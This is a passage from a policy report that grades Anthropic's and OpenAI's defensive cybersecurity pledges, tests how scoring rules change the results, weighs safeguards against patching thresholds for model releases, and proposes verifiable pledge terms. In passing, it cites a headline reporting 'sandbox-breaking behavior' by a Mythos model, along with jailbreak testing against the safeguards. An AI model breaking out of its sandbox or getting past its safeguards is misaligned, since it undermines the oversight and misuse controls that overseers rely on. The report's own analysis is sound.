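| OpenAI: $1M in grants (2023) | No date | 28 projects by March 2025; amount spent unknown | Partly kept | – | Partly kept | No public evidence |
| OpenAI: $10M in credits (February 2026) | No date | Four recipients named, one confirmed | Partly kept | – | Partly kept | No public evidence |
| OpenAI: six months of ChatGPT Pro for maintainers | Six months from activation | One maintainer confirmed; over 1,000 projects "reached" | Kept | No public evidence | Partly kept | No public evidence |
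| OpenAI: Patch the Planet | No date | Public record with 472 merged patches | Kept | Kept | Kept | No public evidence |
| OpenAI: $1B in subsidized use of Daybreak | 3 March 2027 | No usage figures yet | Not yet due | – | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| Anthropic: up to $100M in credits | During the preview | Partners used the model heavily; credits used unknown | Partly kept† | – | Partly kept | No public evidence |
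| Anthropic: $1.5M to Apache | Already paid | Recipient confirmed | Kept | – | Partly kept | No public evidence |
| Anthropic: Mythos Preview for over 40 more organizations | Already given | Anthropic's count; later merged into another program | Kept† | Replaced | Partly kept | No public evidence |
| Anthropic: report on Glasswing | 6 July 2026 | Update of 22 May, short on detail | Kept | – | – | – |
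| Anthropic: opening hashed findings | 135 days after each report | Fewer than half of the first group apparently open a month after the limit | Partly kept | Kept | – | – |
| Anthropic: up to 10,000 Claude subscriptions | Six months from activation | At least one project accepted; total unknown | Partly kept | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| Anthropic: $35M in credits | No date | No recipients named by 9 October | No public evidence | – | No public evidence | No public evidence |
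| Meta: Llama Defenders Program (2025) | No date | No recipient's account apparent | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| Google: Sec-Gemini v1 for selected organizations (2025) | No date | No recipient's account apparent | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence |

The table omits Anthropic's $2.5 million for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, because that money may belong to a grant announced before the launch.

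Delivery looks fairly good where it is publicly visible, but of the 12 outcome grades, 11 are "no public evidence" and one is not yet due. A more generous scorer might grade Glasswing's outcome "partly kept" for the flaws Mozilla fixed in Firefox, if that work counts as part of the project.

No pledge has lapsed. The developers deserve some credit for this, but only three of the 14 pledges set a deadline for delivery.

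### How the counting rule changes the result

Judged on delivery, the developers kept five of the 14 promises in the table and partly kept another five. Three have no public evidence of delivery, and one is not yet due. The share kept depends on how a scorer treats the nine promises not rated as kept, and on whether a $1.5 million promise counts as much as a $1 billion one. The dollar column below covers the six promises that the developers announced as sums of money, which total $1,147.5 million.

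| Rule | Counting pledges equally | Counting dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Only "kept" counts, out of all pledges | 5 of 14 (36%) | $1.5M of $1,147.5M (0.1%) |
| Leave out pledges not yet due | 5 of 13 (38%) | $1.5M of $147.5M (1.0%) |
| Also leave out those with no public evidence | 5 of 10 (50%) | $1.5M of $112.5M (1.3%) |
| Also give half credit for "partly kept" | 7.5 of 10 (75%) | $57M of $112.5M (51%) |

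The same 14 grades can therefore produce a headline figure of 75% or 0.1%. The equal count rises from 38% under the second rule, which treats silence as failure, to 50% under the third, which treats it as unknown.

When we count by dollars, one or two pledges largely determine the result. If OpenAI shows in March that defenders used the full $1 billion, the figure in the first row will rise from 0.1% to 87%, even if nothing else changes. The half credit in the last row is also doubtful when applied to dollars, because it assumes that Anthropic's partners used $50 million in credits, and nobody outside knows the amount. The totals also treat credits as cash.

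Rankings are just as sensitive to scoring choices. If silence counts as unknown, OpenAI kept two of four pledges and Anthropic three of six, so they tie at 50%. If silence counts as failure, Anthropic falls to three of seven (43%) because of the $35 million fund, while OpenAI stays at 50%. Counting the $2.5 million donation as a kept pledge would bring Anthropic back to 50%, so the gap is weak evidence of which company is more reliable.

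Publishing the full set of grades is better than publishing one figure. A scorer who must publish one figure should count pledges equally, leave out those not yet due, and put the number of unknowns next to the result. By this method, five of the ten pledges with evidence were kept, and three more are unknown.

### How scoring goes wrong

Developers who know they will be graded have a reason to make easy promises. Two of the five kept promises, the Apache donation and the access for 40-odd organizations, were things Anthropic said it had already done. These still helped the recipients, but a developer could reach 100% by announcing only finished work. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report whether a commitment changed what they would otherwise have done. A scorer could ask this about every pledge, though the answer will usually come from the developer. Homewood and colleagues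 separate compliance with a framework from whether the framework is good enough. Pledges need the same separation because a developer can keep a promise that was too small to matter.

These rules also favor vague promises. OpenAI never said how many free subscriptions it would give, so one confirmed recipient was enough to earn a "kept". Anthropic offered up to 10,000 and got "partly kept" because it hasn't said how many it gave. Anthropic's promise was more informative but got the lower grade. The Brennan Center's grading has a similar problem, since it applied stricter standards to binding wording than to phrases such as "this might include". That is fair to companies that promised less, but it also rewards them for promising less. Printing the original wording beside each grade would at least let readers see which promises were vague.

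Developers that publish more can also look worse than those that publish less. Anthropic's ledger led to a headline from Poireault about how few fixes Glasswing delivers. In the table, Anthropic's promise to open its findings is scored "partly kept". OpenAI has no equivalent score because it never promised a ledger for Codex Security. If scorers use such a record only to find failures, the sensible response for a developer is to stop publishing it.

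AI Lab Watch, a site that lists AI companies' commitments separately from its scorecard, argues that companies should announce and demonstrate good actions, partly to get credit for them. Grading reporting separately from delivery gives companies some of that credit, but it isn't enough if readers look only at the delivery grade. A scorer can also list major programs that have no public record, with a note that nobody can grade their results.

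A pledge's grade also depends on when it is scored. Garrity notes that Anthropic's ledger received no update between its launch on 22 May and the bulk update at the end of the summer. Someone who scored it in mid-August, after almost three months without a change, might have called it abandoned, but in November it was plainly in use. Scoring every pledge on the same dates, perhaps twice a year, and keeping the old grades visible would show both the gap and the recovery.

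## What the record can tell a release decision

No AI developer appears to have made a release depend on a defensive pledge. Anthropic and OpenAI both held models back in 2026 and later widened access, but their stated conditions concerned safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping attackers. Neither said defenders had to repair a certain amount of software first.

### Anthropic's wider access and the fixes

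When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April, it said it eventually wanted all its users to have models as capable as Mythos Preview, but first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. Its first public model at that level, Claude Fable 5, came out 63 days later. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 the same day. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that look for misuse and pass cybersecurity requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

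The table pairs each step with the nearest count of fixes in open-source software. The August total of reports comes from VulnCheck's count of the ledger, and the other figures come from Anthropic.

| Step | Days since 7 April | Nearest count | Reported flaws patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 for the public, 9 June | 63 | 22 May | 97 of 1,596 (6%) |
| Mythos 5 in Claude Security, 21 August | 136 | Late August | 421 of about 2,300 (18%) |
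| Three access tiers, 6 October | 182 | 2 November | 629 of 5,087 (12%) |
| Fable 5.2 for the public, 9 November | 216 | 2 November | 629 of 5,087 (12%) |

The figures for serious flaws were a little better before the first release. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic estimated it had reported, or 14%. But Anthropic still had another 827 confirmed flaws of that severity to report, and including them lowers the share to 6%.

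The August step was narrower than the June one, because Claude Security customers received scan results and suggested patches but couldn't use Mythos 5 directly. In October, Anthropic let security workers apply to use the model themselves. It checks applicants' identities, asks about their security work and requires protections such as multi-factor authentication, but does not ask them to show that they fix the flaws they find. Two days after opening the tiers, Anthropic wrote that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It evidently didn't require a sufficient reduction before widening access, and may have seen the shortfall as a reason to give more defenders the model.

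Access can also widen without a new tier. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, so most of the newly allowed requests may be harmless ones that the old classifiers blocked by mistake. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic again says it can offer Fable to everyone because of the safeguards.

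### The case for waiting for safeguards

Anthropic argues that because the same model can both repair and attack software, releasing it without safeguards could let almost anyone exploit flawed software cheaply. Safeguards address that danger directly while leaving the model available for everything else.

Delaying a release can also be risky. On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. It thought hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools by then. On this view, a developer that withholds its model until the world's software is repaired may only be withholding it from the people who would make the repairs.

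Anthropic does not appear to have discussed a fixing threshold, which would require some share of known flaws to be fixed before access widens. Another argument against such a rule is that the developer doesn't control when maintainers patch flaws or when users install the patches. The number of known flaws also grows with each model. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Help Net Security that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results on measures of vulnerability discovery in Firefox, even though earlier rounds had left fewer and subtler bugs to find.

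According to Anthropic, the safeguards stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks, though nobody in that test was trying to evade them. An outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably defeats the safeguards) in over 1,000 hours of testing.

### The case for a fixing threshold

The same announcement contains the best evidence for the other side. Anthropic considers it likely impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and it reports that the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. If safeguards fail, the damage an attacker can do depends partly on how many flaws users have already fixed. Fixing a flaw also protects people against attacks that use other companies' models, which Anthropic's classifiers can't block.

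Defenders had reason to want more time. Three security groups, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, concluded in a joint report quoted by CyberScoop that organizations were "likely to be overwhelmed" by attackers using AI to exploit flaws faster than anyone could patch them. That supports some kind of delay, though the quoted passage gives no length or threshold.

Outsiders also had little chance to examine the condition Anthropic did set. On 2 June the company wrote that it had not built robust enough safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. On 9 June it announced its safeguards were ready. The tests may have finished that week, since 1,000 hours of bounty work must have started earlier or involved many people at once. But Anthropic had not told outsiders what result would count as ready, so a safeguards condition can be as hard to check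 as a vague pledge.

A threshold would have to be written carefully, because one based on the share of reported flaws that are patched would reward a developer for reporting less. Suppose Anthropic had required that 15% of all reported flaws be patched before each step. It would have met the rule in August and failed it in October. The number of patches rose by half in between, but Anthropic's reports more than doubled, so the share fell.

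Following one fixed group of reports avoids this. If Fable 5 could not have been released until maintainers had patched half of the flaws reported by 22 May, it would probably still have been on hold on 2 November, a delay of almost five months. By that date, at most 39% of the group had a known patch, or about 51% after a generous allowance for duplicates. Whether the delay would have been worthwhile depends mostly on how well the safeguards hold and on whether it would have made anyone patch faster.

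The threshold should also count installed fixes where possible. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows kernel flaw that was already public.

### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above High. A Critical model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It concluded that the stronger protections reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release Astra under its own rules.

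OpenAI calls helping defenders "a central pillar of our safety approach" in the same post. It cites Daybreak Blue, a program that gives approved defenders general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for security work. A small group of testers would get Astra's advanced cyber abilities first, and access through Daybreak Blue would follow.

OpenAI did not make the launch depend on anything these defenders achieved. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gave seven main points about the safety of the launch, including resistance to jailbreaks, better alignment and monitoring, but none was a defensive program. OpenAI announced its $1 billion Daybreak pledge the same day, with a six-month target for using the credits, so the launch could not have depended on their use.

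Only defenders' access had to wait on a defensive consideration. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would expand Daybreak Blue access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration" to help defenders while limiting misuse. Some defenders may not have waited long, because Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* says approved Daybreak participants could use the model for authorized security research on launch day. Paying ChatGPT users were due to get the model within days.

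OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for vetted defenders on 10 August, before Astra's launch and days after announcing its delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The specialized version of the new model took longer; OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* is dated 5 November, nine weeks after Astra's launch.

During testing, Astra found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and OpenAI was still disclosing them on 1 September. OpenAI could have promised not to release Astra until Google had issued fixes for both. It apparently made no such promise, and even keeping one would have addressed only a tiny part of the risk.

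### What tracking can and cannot show

A checker can usually establish whether a developer delivered what it pledged and how late. With a fixed list of flaws, the checker can also estimate how much of the defenders' head start has passed and what they have accomplished in that time.

In June, Anthropic forecast that many rivals would have models like Mythos by some date between 2 December 2026 and 2 June 2027. If the earliest date is right, the Glasswing launch gave defenders a head start of 239 days. By 2 November, 209 of those days (87%) had passed, and maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws. If the latest date is right, about half of the head start had passed. The forecast could be wrong in either direction, and OpenAI had already released Astra in September, though with safeguards. Even so, a decision-maker could see from these figures that patching was progressing far more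 slowly than the head start was running out.

The record can't show how many attacks the patches prevented. An attack that never happens leaves no trace, and an attacker who finds one flaw fixed may use another. Some flaws would have stayed hidden for years without the developer's help, so fixing them early prevented no attacks during those years. Somebody else was about to find other flaws anyway, perhaps including one of the PHP flaws.

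A checker also cannot see what the developer would have done without the pledge. Anthropic might have released Fable 5 on 9 June even if Glasswing had fixed nothing, since its stated condition for release was safeguards. Internal documents from before the decision could settle this.

### Discounting the next promise

Someone weighing a release still has to decide how much to count on a new pledge. One simple method is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Suppose a developer kept 7 of the 10 pledges that have fallen due. The estimated chance that it keeps the next one is

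(7 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 0.67.

The two imaginary cases keep a short record from producing certainty. A developer that had kept its only pledge would get 0.67 rather than 1, and one with no record would get 0.5. The rule comes from assuming that, before the record is considered, every possible rate of promise-keeping is equally likely.

If the new pledge would get 300 serious flaws fixed before similar models spread, the decision-maker would expect about 200 fixes. If only half the users were likely to install them in time, those 200 fixes would give about as much protection as 100 that everyone installed. These numbers are illustrative, and ten pledges are too few to estimate the developer's follow-through rate precisely. Under the same assumptions, the true rate has a 95% chance of lying between 39% and 89%.

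The 0.67 estimate is misleading when the next pledge is unlike the earlier ones. For example, keeping seven promises to donate money already set aside is weak evidence that a developer can get $1 billion in credits used within six months. The estimate also assumes that pledges succeed or fail independently, but one budget cut could end several at once.

Missing evidence can also change the estimate. If three more pledges had come due and nobody could tell whether the developer kept them, the estimate would range from 0.53 if all three were broken to 0.73 if all three were kept. The December grades also lack evidence for some pledges. Five of the ten pledges with evidence were kept, which gives (5 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 0.50, but this counts the other five as broken when they were partly kept, and it combines pledges from different developers.

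Even a good estimate covers delivery alone, not whether anyone uses what the developer delivers.

### What happened when drug regulators accepted promises

US drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem since 1992. Under accelerated approval, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug for a serious illness based on early evidence, such as shrinking tumors, that the drug will probably help patients live longer or better. The company must then run a further trial to confirm the benefit. Patients get the drug sooner, and the FDA accepts the company's promise to provide the rest of the evidence later.

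Companies often kept these promises late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department examined 278 accelerated approvals and found that 104 still had unfinished confirmatory trials. Of those 104, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date, which is 34% of the unfinished cases and 13% of all the approvals. *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin et al., 2017) covered a broader set of studies that the FDA had asked for in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years later, companies had completed just over half of the studies and had not started a fifth of them.

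For a long time, the FDA had few ways to act quickly when a trial failed. It approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. Results from the confirmatory trial in 2019 showed that the drug didn't work. The agency's drug center proposed withdrawing the approval in October 2020, but the company contested this, and the approval ended only in April 2023, 30 months later.

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a company have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, and a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug. The agency first used that procedure on Pepaxto, a cancer drug, and took about seven months from proposal to final decision. This is encouraging but thin evidence, because it is one case and Pepaxto's maker had already stopped selling the drug in the United States.

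The power to ask for a trial before approval seems the more useful one to copy, because a company has the strongest reason to begin the work while it is still waiting for permission. For an AI model, the equivalent would be for the developer to hire reviewers, get maintainers' agreement and start the first patches before widening access, instead of announcing all of this on launch day.

Withdrawal carries over less well to AI models. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, and Anthropic once suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before restoring them. But switching off a model doesn't undo an attack already carried out, and a developer can't recall a model whose files the public has downloaded. The FDA is also separate from the companies it regulates, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic mostly write their own release conditions and decide whether they have met them. Sam Altman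 told reporters that Astra went through a White House review, but OpenAI's participation was voluntary.

### Writing a pledge that can count

A pledge can affect a release decision only if someone can check it before the decision, or if missing it later changes what the developer is allowed to do. The following example, with invented amounts and percentages, shows how a developer might write such a pledge for a model due on 1 March 2027.

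| Date | Milestone | Who confirms it | If the developer misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | $10 million in cash deposited with a foundation; hashes published for 500 serious flaws already reported to maintainers | The foundation and an outside reviewer | The launch waits |
| 1 June 2027 | 40% of the 500 patched in a release; credits awarded and used published | Maintainers and the reviewer | Cyber safeguards stay as strict as at launch |
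| 1 September 2027 | 70% patched, with the fixes available in the main Linux distributions where they apply | Maintainers and distributors | The next, broader access tier waits |

If the list of 500 is fixed at launch, new discoveries can't lower the score and the developer can't quietly drop the difficult flaws. The developer could still fill the list with easy ones, so the reviewer should draw the 500 at random from all the serious flaws the developer has reported. A patch's availability in distributions is an imperfect measure of whether it has been installed, but anyone can check it, and the wolfSSL case showed how far availability can lag behind the original patch.

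The developer should also make reporting a condition of free access, to avoid gaps like those in Glasswing's patch figures. Each partner could tell the reviewer how many flaws it found and fixed, without technical details, and the reviewer could publish the totals. Very small recipients might need an exemption, since reporting would add to a volunteer maintainer's paperwork.

GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund is a working example of staged payments. *What 50 open source projects taught us about security* describes the fund's fourth session, which invested more than $500,000 across 50 projects. Each project gets $10,000, with $6,000 paid during a three-week training sprint and $2,000 at each of two security check-ins, after six and twelve months. GitHub ties the money to verified improvements, and holding back 40% gives GitHub a reason to return and maintainers a reason to continue the work.

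But GitHub's payments give the recipients a reason to finish, and in a defensive pledge the developer needs that reason. If the developer paid in stages, it would save money whenever the work fell behind. Depositing the full $10 million with a foundation at the start would remove that incentive. The foundation could pay $6 million for the first round of work and $2 million at each later date, and give any leftover money to other maintainers rather than return it to the developer.

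Cutting off defenders because too few flaws were fixed would make the problem worse, so the penalties in the table apply to loosening the safeguards and opening broader tiers, and existing defenders keep their access. Maintainers must also be free to decide that a reported flaw isn't worth fixing. When they do, the reviewer should replace it with another chosen at random. Otherwise, the developer will have a reason to press volunteers for patches they consider pointless.

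The hardest objection is that waiting until September may protect nobody if another company releases a similar model without safeguards in April. The pledge could allow for this by naming such a release in advance as an exception and having the reviewer, rather than the developer, decide whether it has happened. A developer that won't accept these terms alone could still accept the first row, which requires only that the money and the list of flaws be in place before the launch.
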